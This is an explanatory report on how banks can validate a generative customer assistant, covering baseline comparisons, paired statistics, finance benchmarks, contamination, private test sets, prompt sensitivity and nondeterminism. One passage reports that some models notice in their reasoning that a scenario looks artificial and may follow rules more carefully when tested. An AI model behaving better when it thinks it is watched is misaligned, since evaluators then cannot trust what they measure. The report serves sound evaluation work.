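Benchmarking means different things to bank validators and AI developers. A validator compares the model under review with a benchmark model, such as the credit bureau's score that the scorecard's validators used. An AI developer runs a model on a benchmark test set, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Federal Reserve and the other two US agencies used the validators' meaning in their 2026 guidance. Vendors that advertise benchmark results nearly always mean results on test sets.

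A bank can use published test scores to shortlist foundation models. But it has to compare the assistant with the alternatives on its own customers' questions to decide whether the assistant is good enough and whether it should be generative at all.

### Choosing a benchmark model

Bhattacharyya and colleagues think a bank must justify the complexity of a generative model by testing simpler alternatives. Their example is extractive summarization, in which software copies the most important sentences from a document instead of writing new ones.

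For the assistant, the equivalent is a search page. The bank keeps its search program but shows customers the two closest passages instead of sending them to a foundation model. The page can't invent a fee, because every sentence on it comes from a policy document. However, it also can't combine passages or explain how the rules apply to someone who was in hospital. Suppose the validators try both methods on their 800 test questions, 200 from each cluster:

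| Cluster | Share of real questions | Assistant: acceptable replies | Search page: acceptable results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card fees | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Card payments and disputes | 34% | 97% | 70% |
| Mortgage rules | 15% | 94% | 76% |
| Missed mortgage payments | 1% | 80% | 88% |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | 96.9% | 81.1% |

The foundation model gives customers about 6,300 more acceptable answers a month, which justifies its added complexity overall. That complexity isn't justified for questions about missed mortgage payments, where the search page does better by eight points, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with 200 questions. The bank could show approved passages for those questions and use the foundation model for the rest, if its software can reliably tell the two kinds of question apart.

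If the bank has chosen a generative application but not a vendor, the natural comparison is with a second foundation model. The validators should keep the documents, search program and guardrails the same for both models, because the rest of the application can greatly affect the scores. Tidalwave and Columbia University's *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude 4.5 scored 84.2 inside a mortgage application and 71.4 by itself. The test had only 90 questions, and Tidalwave sells the application, but the gap is large.

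The instructions are an exception. If the bank's developers spent three months refining them for model A, model B will look worse than it is. The developers should write separate instructions for each model, spend similar effort on both, and refine them using questions that aren't in the final test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also accept a larger model as a benchmark, even though it may cost too much to deploy. The comparison would show the bank how many errors it could remove by spending more.

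The third comparator is the staff who answered these questions before. Validators can give them the same questions in writing, with their usual tools and time limits, and mix their replies with the assistant's so that graders don't know which is which. Suppose staff mention the fee waiver in 78 of 100 late-payment cases and the assistant mentions it in 92. The bank should still fix the eight omissions, but switching the assistant off and returning the questions to staff would lead to more of them.

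Validators should also read the bad replies, because people and models may fail in different ways. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compared AI agents with human experts on long financial modelling tasks and found that a gap as small as 6% often reflected systemic faults that made the finished work hard to audit.

### Testing whether a difference is real

Suppose the bank wants to replace foundation model A with a cheaper model B. The validators choose 500 questions that need information from at least two passages, which are harder than average, and put each question to both versions of the assistant. The invented results are:

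| | B acceptable | B unacceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A acceptable | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| A unacceptable | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

A scores 88% and B scores 85%. The gap of 3 points comes entirely from the 65 questions that only one of them got right. If b is the number that only A got right, c the number that only B got right, and n the total, the standard error of the gap is

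√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(65 − 0.45) ÷ 500 = 1.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 3 ± 1.96 × 1.6, or from −0.1 to 6.1 points. It barely includes zero, so the validators can't rule out that the two models are equally good.

This comparison is paired because both models answered the same questions. If each had answered its own random set of 500, the standard error would have been 2.2 points and the interval would have run from −1.2 to 7.2. Pairing helps because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

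An interval that includes zero doesn't prove the models equal. Say the bank decided before the test that it would accept a loss of up to 2 points in return for B's lower price. The true loss could be as high as 6 points, so the result doesn't justify the switch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size δ, the bank needs about

n = 7.85 × s²/δ²

questions, where s² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. In this example s² is 0.129, so a gap of 3 points takes about 1,130 questions.

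The same method works when graders give partial credit or the validators run each question several times. The validators average the runs for each question, subtract B's average from A's, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n. Extra runs reduce the noise from random sampling of words but don't make up for having too few questions.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the validators wrote ten questions from each of 50 documents, a model that misreads one document may get several questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.1 between the differences on questions from the same document, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points. Writing one or two questions from each of many documents is better.

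### Finance test sets in late 2026

Public finance test sets mostly cover the work of investment analysts. One is Finance Agent, run by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. A typical question is how Home Depot's inventory efficiency compares with Lowe's. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* explains that each question has several weighted checks and that a reply scores zero if it fails an essential one. Counting only perfect replies, instead of giving partial credit, lowered models' scores by 11 to 13 points. In June 2026, models scored above 70% on summarizing filings and basic calculations but no higher than 23% on financial modelling.

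Another test, also called *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), sets open-ended investment research tasks and checks each answer against an average of 52.5 criteria. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues work for Samaya AI, whose own system came first. Samaya also keeps about 4,300 similar queries for future releases and internal development. If it tuned its system on them, it had an advantage over the other developers.

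The closest public match to the customer assistant is τ-Banking, a test introduced in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). It uses an imaginary bank with 698 policy documents. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent has to search the documents, talk to the customer and change the right records in the bank's database. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it instead.

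*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on mortgage applications, with tasks such as matching payroll deposits to employer records. Vals AI has retired two older finance tests. Its *CorpFin* covers credit agreements, which can exceed 200 pages, and its *TaxEval* covers tax questions.

The best published scores are:

| Test set | Best score | Model or system | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
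| Finance Agent v2.1 | 69.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 | In use; results of November 2026 |
| FrontierFinance (investment research) | 56.0% | Samaya's system; the best general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2% | In use; results of August 2026 |
| τ-Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Dropped from a leading index in September 2026 |
| MortarBench | 80.5% | CRIT, the researchers' own method for calibrating a model's confidence; the best general model by itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.1% | Results of June 2026, for models since replaced |
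| CorpFin | 73.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Retired August 2026 |
| TaxEval | 80.4% | Muse Spark 1.2 | Retired September 2026 |

The τ-Banking score comes from *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page by Artificial Analysis, another testing company. When Shi and colleagues published the test in March 2026, the best model completed only 25.5% of tasks. The best score was only 39.7% even when the researchers gave the models every document they needed, so finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty.

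Shi and colleagues also measured how often a model completes a task in every one of several attempts. No model completed more than 13.4% of tasks in all four of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, with a 25.5% chance of success each time, the figure would have been 0.4%. The models could therefore do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, and a bank would need to know which tasks fall into each group.

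The leading models have similar scores on the Finance Agent benchmark. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, at $4.83 per test. Inkling 2 Small ranks sixth, scoring 67.5% at $0.18 per test. A bank that picked the top model could pay about 27 times as much for a two-point gain that could be due to chance on a test of a few hundred questions.

### Why a public score says little about the bank's own use

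Published test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Suppose 20% of a test's questions have leaked, and a model has memorised all their answers but can answer only 70% of the other questions. It will score 76%. Developers can cause such leaks by accident, because they collect training text from the same web on which researchers publish tests.

Leaks can also happen in the software around the model. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline*, a test of airline customer service, after finding test questions in the agent's file of worked examples.

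Other tests become saturated, meaning they no longer separate good models from better ones. This can happen at scores well below 100%. Vals AI retired CorpFin when the best model had scored only 73.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.4% on it, only 1.3 points more than the much older GPT-4.1. Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself, since questions can be ambiguous and answer keys can be wrong. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some tasks in τ-bench, the family of tests that includes τ-Banking, are still impossible to solve or have no single correct outcome.

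Testing companies respond by replacing their tests. After an August 2026 update that included a new version of τ-Banking and better automated graders, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores across the updated tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known set of science questions from its overall index because it considered them saturated, and raised the weight of questions and answers it keeps private from 20% to 40%. Later that month, it also replaced τ-Banking. A bank that cites a score therefore has to record the version of the test.

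Even a fresh, correct test may not measure the ability its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability researchers claim to measure. Nearly every benchmark had a weakness. About 22% didn't define the ability, and of the definitions given, 48% were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 32% compared models with people, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

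The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, so it doesn't cover most of the finance tests above. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately with each other. But the central problem applies to finance as well. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators, where the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

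The customer assistant has the same problem with τ-Banking. Shi and colleagues generated their documents from one structured database so that they would be consistent, but the bank's 1,200 documents come from many departments and may contradict one another. The agent in τ-Banking also has to change records, which the assistant can't do, and the test doesn't measure how clearly the agent explains a fee. A test's name can be even more misleading. Vals AI's *MortgageTax* measures how well models extract data from images of tax certificates, which has little to do with explaining mortgage rules.

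A model's general ranking is no better guide. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and Google ranked seventh among AI developers. On Finance Agent in November, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.8%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 60.4% and cost about four times as much. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that success on τ-Banking depends on knowledge the model doesn't already have. Models also don't already know what is in most organisations' internal documents.

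The published score may also come from a different copy of the model, since the companies that host an open-weight model don't all run it the same way. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 hosted endpoints with its own copies of the same models, and 24 of the endpoints scored statistically lower.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that some models write, in their reasoning before an answer, that a scenario looks artificial. The clues might be an obviously invented bank or a customer who writes like a language model. Recognising a test doesn't help a model state a fee it has no information about, but it could make the model follow rules more carefully, such as the ban on recommending a particular mortgage. The assistant would then look safer in the test than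 it is.

The bank can check for this by putting the same requests to the assistant in two styles. Suppose the assistant recommends a mortgage in response to one of 200 exam-like questions, but in response to nine of 200 versions that the validators wrote to resemble real chats, with typing errors and small talk. The difference may come from the wording rather than from any recognition of the test, and the validators can't easily tell which. Either way, they should report the result from the realistic chats, because customers write that way.

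### Building a private test set

A bank can avoid most of these problems by using its own questions. It can draw them from the clusters of real and generated questions in the validation plan, but each question also needs an agreed answer. In the study by Shi and colleagues, two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked each one. They confirmed that the listed documents were enough to solve it and worked through at least one solution by hand. After running the models, the researchers checked the results again for shortcuts. The bank could do the same with two experienced customer service staff.

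The answer to each question should be a short list of yes-or-no criteria, like those for the automated judge, with some marked as essential. If mentioning the fee waiver is essential, a reply that leaves it out fails even if the rest is good. Each question also needs a date. Zhang and colleagues date every query because the right answer in finance changes over time. If the bank raises its late fee to $32, correct replies will fail against an answer key that still lists $30.

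The validators then divide the questions. Vals AI splits Finance Agent into 27 public questions, 450 that other companies can license, and 450 that it never releases and uses for its published scores. The bank could give its developers 300 questions to practise on and keep 500 for the validators.

The split is needed because developers can overfit a test without cheating. Suppose they try 20 versions of the assistant's instructions on the same 500 questions and keep the one that scores highest. Even if all 20 are equally good, that version will score about 2 points above the average by luck, assuming that any two versions differ by chance as much as models A and B did. The validators' 500 questions give a fair estimate of its performance only if nobody used them to choose it.

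The bank has to send its test questions to the vendor's model, so keeping them secret requires a contract that forbids the vendor to train on them and limits how long it can store them. If another vendor supplies the automated scorer, that vendor's contract needs the same terms, because the scorer also receives the answers. The bank also has to keep the test file out of the document library that the assistant searches and out of the examples in the assistant's instructions. Bean and colleagues also recommend putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the file. If a later model can complete the sequence, the file was probably in its training data, but failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the file wasn't.

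The bank should replace some questions regularly, perhaps a quarter of them every three months, and retire any that have leaked or that rely on a policy that has changed. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so on the day they switch sets, the validators should run both on the same version of the assistant. If it scores 88% on the old set and 85% on the new one, they know the 3-point drop didn't come from a change in the assistant.

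A much bigger drop could be a sign of leakage. Suppose the assistant scores 92% on the old questions and 85% on new ones of the same kind. To check whether the new questions are harder, the validators can try both sets on an older model released before anyone wrote either set. If the older model does equally well on both, the assistant's high score on the old questions probably reflects exposure to them.

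### What guidance would have to specify

The US agencies recommend benchmarking without saying what a bank should compare its model with. Guidance could call for comparing a generative application with the simplest method that might do the job and with the process the application replaces. A bank that compared its assistant only with another foundation model would not find out whether a search page answers questions about missed mortgage payments better.

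A single minimum sample size wouldn't work for every use. With the variance in the example above, detecting a 1-point gap would take about 10,000 questions, far more than most banks could grade by hand. Guidance could instead require each bank to state in advance the smallest difference that would change its decision, and then use enough questions to detect it.

The bank should report a confidence interval with every comparison, along with the number of runs per question and the number of versions the developers tried. Without the number of versions, an examiner can't tell whether a higher score is a real improvement or just the luckiest result from, say, 20 attempts.

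Guidance would also have to cover who wrote the test questions and when, whether anyone has published them, and who has seen them since. A bank could then use a public score to shortlist models, but not as its main evidence for approving one. Bean and colleagues suggest that researchers publish a checklist for their benchmarks and explain every item they skip. If supervisors asked banks for the same, a small bank could still run a modest test, and its examiner would know what the test left out.

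## Sensitivity analysis: what happens when wording, settings or documents change

Sensitivity analysis tests whether the assistant treats two versions of the same question alike, which the bank can't learn from benchmarking. A customer who types "was in hospital, do i still get charged" needs the same information as one who writes in full sentences, and the bank has to try both versions to check that both customers get it.

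### Why text has no small step

The scorecard's validators could tell that a move from 69% to 71% of an applicant's card limits was small, because both figures lie on a scale. Text has no such scale. Turning "can" into "can't" adds two characters and reverses the meaning, whereas a customer can replace nearly every word of a question and still ask the same thing. Embeddings don't solve the problem, since they often miss a negation. Validators therefore have to decide in advance what each change should do to the reply:

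| What the validators change | Should leave the answer alone | Should alter the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "Will I be charged?" becomes "Is there a fee?" | "Two days late" becomes "two days early" |
| Spelling and grammar | Typing errors, no capital letters | An error that changes an amount |
| Format | Extra line breaks or quotation marks | None |
| Retrieved documents | The same five passages in another order | The late fee in the passage rises from $30 to $32 |
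| The bank's instructions | The same rules in other words | A new rule, such as sending all fee disputes to staff |
| Temperature | Any setting the bank might use | None |
| Model version | A newer foundation model | None, unless the old answer was wrong |
| Facts about the customer | Her name, or another hint of the group she belongs to (a bias test) | Her last fee waiver was three months ago, not fourteen |

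The assistant can react too much or too little to a change in its input. Suppose a customer asks for the monthly payment on a $200,000 mortgage over 25 years. The answer is $1,169 at 5% interest and $1,289 at 6%. The assistant is too sensitive if a typing error elsewhere in her message changes the figure, and not sensitive enough if it gives $1,169 at both rates.

The bank has to test whether the assistant's answer stays the same after harmless edits and whether it changes correctly after important ones, because an assistant can do well on one test by doing badly on the other. If it answered every question about late fees with the same paragraph, it would pass every test of rewording, but it would also offer a waiver to a customer who had one three months ago and can't have another. The validators should therefore report the share of harmless edits that changed the answer separately from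 the share of important edits that failed to change it correctly.

Sudjianto and colleagues also recommend giving the system contradictory information and asking about topics its documents don't cover. If two retrieved passages list different late fees, the assistant should probably pass the question to staff instead of choosing a fee.

### From variants to scores

The validators first choose factors that vary in real use, which they can find in the assistant's logs. If a third of customers write on a phone without capital letters, testing that matters more than testing an unusual separator between paragraphs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest making harmless edits to the retrieved passages as well as the question, since the model reads both.

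Next, they generate the variants. Software can add typing errors or shuffle passages, and a language model can write paraphrases. However, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Brittlebench* that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to answer than the original because it standardizes the language. Some variants should therefore come from real customers.

Someone then has to check that each supposedly harmless variant is harmless. Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept everything needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples for each pairing of a test set with a type of change. For the riskiest types, such as typing errors and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per pairing. Overall, 99.8% of the examples kept all the crucial information. The bank's questions may need closer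 checking, because deleting "not" from "I have not missed a payment" changes the facts of the case.

Finally, the validators give the assistant each variant several times and grade the replies with the same yes-or-no criteria they use in other tests. Two replies can differ even when nothing has changed, so with only one run per variant, the validators would attribute some of that random variation to the wording.

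### The spread and the first-order index

The simplest summary is the spread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define as the best score minus the worst across a set of equivalent prompts. (A prompt is the text that a model receives.)

In this invented example, the validators take the question from the customer who paid late and write it in three ways. They put the passage about the waiver either first or last among the five retrieved passages. They run each of the six combinations 100 times and count the replies that mention the waiver:

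| Wording | Waiver passage first | Waiver passage last | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Casual | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Misspelled | 92% | 70% | 81% |
| Average | 94% | 84% | 89% |

The spread is 96 − 70, or 26 points. It tells the bank how bad the worst combination is, but not which factor is responsible. For that, validators can use the first-order index

S = Var(E[Y|X]) ÷ Var(Y)

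Here Y is the score, X is one factor, and E[Y|X] is the average score at each level of that factor. The index S is the share of the variance in scores that the factor explains by itself. The six scores have a variance of 75.7 around their average of 89. The three wording averages (94, 92 and 81) have a variance of 32.7, so S for wording is 32.7 ÷ 75.7, or 0.43. The two averages for passage order have a variance of 25, so S for order is 0.33.

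The remaining 0.24 comes from the interaction between the two factors: the effect of one depends on the other. Validators who changed one thing at a time would miss it. From a baseline of the standard wording with the waiver passage first, misspelling the question lowers the score by 4 points, and so does moving the passage. Those validators would therefore expect a score of about 88% with both changes, but the actual score is 70%.

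The spread tends to grow as the validators add variants, even if the variants have no real effect. If ten wordings all had a true rate of 90% and the validators ran each one 100 times, luck alone would produce a spread of about 9 points on average. A spread of 26 points across six combinations is much larger than luck would explain.

The index depends on what Y stands for. In the calculation above, Y was the score of a whole combination. If Y is a single reply, which either mentions the waiver or doesn't, the total variance is 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.098. Differences between the six combinations account for about 8% of that, and variation between repeated runs of the same combination accounts for the other 92%. Wording therefore explains 43% of the variance in combination scores but 3% of the variance in single replies, so a bank has to say which variance it is reporting.

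### More wordings or more repeats

Suppose the validators can afford to grade 100 replies to this question. They could run one wording 100 times, or 100 wordings once each. If w is the number of wordings and r the number of runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√(σ²_w/w + σ²_r/(w × r))

where σ²_w is the variance between wordings and σ²_r is the variance between runs of one wording. With invented values of 0.02 and 0.08, the choices compare as follows:

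| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 14.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 points |

Testing more wordings is almost always better, although somebody has to write and check them. Each wording must be run at least twice to separate the effect of wording from random variation, and two runs are enough. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to the same problem. For banks, a relevant warning in the paper is that close agreement between repeated runs supports conclusions only about the one prompt and model that produced them.

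Averaging makes sense only over interchangeable variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the same task, grading criteria, inserted content, answer format and reasoning setting. The bank should report results separately for each temperature and model version, because it uses only one setting at a time and an average over several would not describe the assistant that customers use.

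The share of variance that comes from repeated sampling can depend on what is being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured it for two qualities of creative writing. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, the figures were 4% and 34%, respectively. The bank could find a similar contrast between, say, the accuracy of a reply and its length.

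*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that repeat effects explained only about 1% of the variance on reasoning tasks. This need not contradict those figures, because the 1% covers only shifts in the score of a whole run. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and that would include single answers that changed between runs but cancelled out in the total. A model's average score can therefore stay stable even if the answers individual customers get change from run to run.

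### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing replies word for word would exaggerate the assistant's inconsistency, because two replies can differ in every sentence and still tell the customer the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring variation in meaning instead.

Their method has three steps. Software draws several answers to the same question. It then uses an entailment model to compare the answers, and puts two in the same group only if each one implies the other. Finally, it calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them:

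H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

p(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar estimate it by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. A bank whose vendor doesn't supply probabilities can use the share of answers in each group instead.

Suppose the assistant answers the late-fee question ten times. In seven answers, staff can waive the fee on request; in two, the customer must pay it; and in one, the waiver is automatic. The entropy is 0.36 × 0.7 + 1.61 × 0.2 + 2.30 × 0.1, or about 0.80. If all ten answers had meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0, even if the wording differed.

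The two-way comparison helps catch omissions. "The fee is $30, but staff can waive it" implies "The fee is $30", but the second sentence doesn't imply the first, so the software separates them. But a harmless extra detail, such as the bank's opening hours, also puts a reply in a group of its own. For replies of 80 words, validators would do better to extract the statements about the waiver and compare only those.

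Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend this kind of measure where a bank can't reproduce a model's output exactly. It doesn't measure accuracy, so an assistant that denied the waiver ten times out of ten would have an entropy of 0 whether or not that was correct. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains that semantic entropy captures the uncertainty in one model's answers, but not the uncertainty about whether that model is the right one.

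### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Early chat models were extremely sensitive to trivial changes in prompt format. Sclar and colleagues (2023) tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using models that included several sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. The formats differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. The median gap in accuracy between a task's best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. The sensitivity persisted in larger models and when the prompt included more worked examples.

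Prompt format could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points in another format. Vendors have long since replaced these models, but the study shows why researchers now distrust a score from a single prompt.

Some of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Many earlier studies accepted answers only in one exact form, or compared the probabilities the model gave each option and ignored its written answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six test sets, using 12 prompt templates, and had a language model judge whether each answer was right. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points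 under the old scoring to half a point. The templates also ranked four open-weight models much more consistently, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual answers. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates. The rest switched between right and wrong at least once, although the averages hardly moved. Those switches matter to a bank's customer, who asks a question in one wording and gets one answer.

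Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models in *Brittlebench*, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They made harmless changes to well-known test questions and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each type. These are the average falls, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice test sets:

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | Paraphrases |
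| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Stray characters around the prompt lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points but had almost no effect on the two commercial models. The commercial models were no better at handling errors inside words. Letting Claude reason before answering made it more accurate but only slightly reduced its average loss from word-level changes, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

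Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better with more. Both vendors have also released newer models since. The results are still a good reason to test the assistant with typing errors, because customers often make them.

Harmless changes accounted for about half of the variance in whether answers were correct for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares include interactions between the wording and the question, so they aren't comparable with a first-order index. They are also upper limits, because each question had only one run per variant and some of the differences may have been random.

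In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example across four models. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The bank's developers therefore can't solve the problem by searching for the best wording of the assistant's instructions, since a version that improves answers about card fees may worsen those about mortgage rules.

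All of these experiments used changes that should not affect the answer. They can't show whether a model's answer would change if the interest rate were different, so the bank has to write those tests itself.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Some vendors no longer let customers choose the temperature. With vendors that still do, the same question often produces different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and the replies should be identical.

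The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions in a model's calculations changes from one request to the next. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. The bank's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment, although none of their text enters it.

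*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the two most likely candidates have almost equal scores. The model then generates every later token from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, which illustrates why a bank should compare the meanings of answers.

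The lab then changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made generation slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the method as a poor fit for real services and suggests that the slowdown may be why firms mostly use repeatable generation for debugging and verification.

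A bank can't fix the problem by setting a seed, the starting number for a random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not the model's arithmetic.

Besides batching, a server's reuse of stored calculations from an earlier request can change the answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect in requests sent one at a time, so that other users couldn't affect them. The assistant sends the same two pages of instructions with every question, which is the kind of repeated text that vendors store. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved test scores by up to 16.6 points.

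Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured the effect on financial tasks. They had five models answer questions about banks' annual filings using retrieval, write short client messages, and turn requests into database queries. With 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature, the study had 480 runs. The table gives the share of runs with identical output for two of the tasks:

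| Model | Filings, temperature 0 | Filings, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and treat the largest as non-compliant. Their evidence is too weak for that. With 16 runs, a model that scores 100% could have a true rate as low as 81%. They counted any difference in wording as a failure, so the 12.5% result could largely reflect harmless rephrasing. Thinking Machines Lab also got perfectly repeatable answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B by changing the serving software, so size can't be the whole explanation. Both researchers also work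 at IBM, which makes Granite.

The study's comparison of tasks is more useful because the assistant answers questions from retrieved documents. Most of the models gave varying answers on that task but wrote identical database queries every time.

Khatchadourian and Franco also stress that a repeatable answer can still be wrong. A small model that always leaves out the waiver is worse for customers than a large one that mentions it in varying words. If the bank needs to show an examiner what a customer read, it should store the reply, because even a perfectly repeatable model would reproduce it only until the vendor changed something.

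### Setting factors, sample sizes and tolerances

A bank could satisfy a general instruction to "perform sensitivity analysis" by adding a few typing errors to ten questions, so guidance would have to name the minimum set of factors to test. For an application like the assistant, these should include wording, spelling, the order of retrieved documents, repeated identical runs, and temperature if the bank can set it. The bank should also have to test changes that ought to alter the answer, because otherwise an assistant that ignores what customers tell it could meet the standard.

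The number of variants should depend on the failure rate the bank wants to rule out. If harmless edits changed the answer 5% of the time, 59 independent variants would all pass only about one time in 20, so a bank that sees no failures in 59 can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 variants with no failures. The variants should come from many different questions, since rewordings of one question reveal little about the others. The bank should also report the number of runs per variant and test at least some factors in combination.

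Tolerances should depend on materiality. Bhattacharyya and colleagues base the minimum amount of testing on a model's risk rating, and the pass mark could be based on the same rating. A bank might accept a change of meaning in 5% of variants for questions about replacing a lost card, but only 1% for questions about missed mortgage payments. Differences in wording alone need no limit in customer chats, though a legally required disclosure may have to be identical every time.

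The bank should set a limit for the worst common combination of conditions as well as for the average. In the invented example, 89% of replies mentioned the waiver overall, but only 70% did when the customer misspelled her question and the passage about the waiver came last. A separate limit would make the bank deal with that case, perhaps by having the search program always put passages about waivers first.

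## Testing for bias in decisions, advice and quality of service

A customer's name is irrelevant to a question about late fees, so changing it should not change the assistant's answer. If the answers get consistently worse when the name suggests a different race or sex, the assistant is biased, and the bank may be breaking the law.

A generative application can treat customers unequally in its decisions, in its advice and in how often it gets things right. The assistant can't approve loans, but it does decide when to pass a customer to staff, and it could do that more readily for some people than for others. It could tell one late payer about the fee waiver and send another a reminder to pay on time, although neither reply contains a false statement. It could also apply the same rules to everyone but make more mistakes when customers write in Spanish or in a dialect. A bank has to test for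 each problem separately, because an application can be free of one and still have the others. (Hateful language about a group is a different problem, which banks test for as toxic content.)

### Standard question sets

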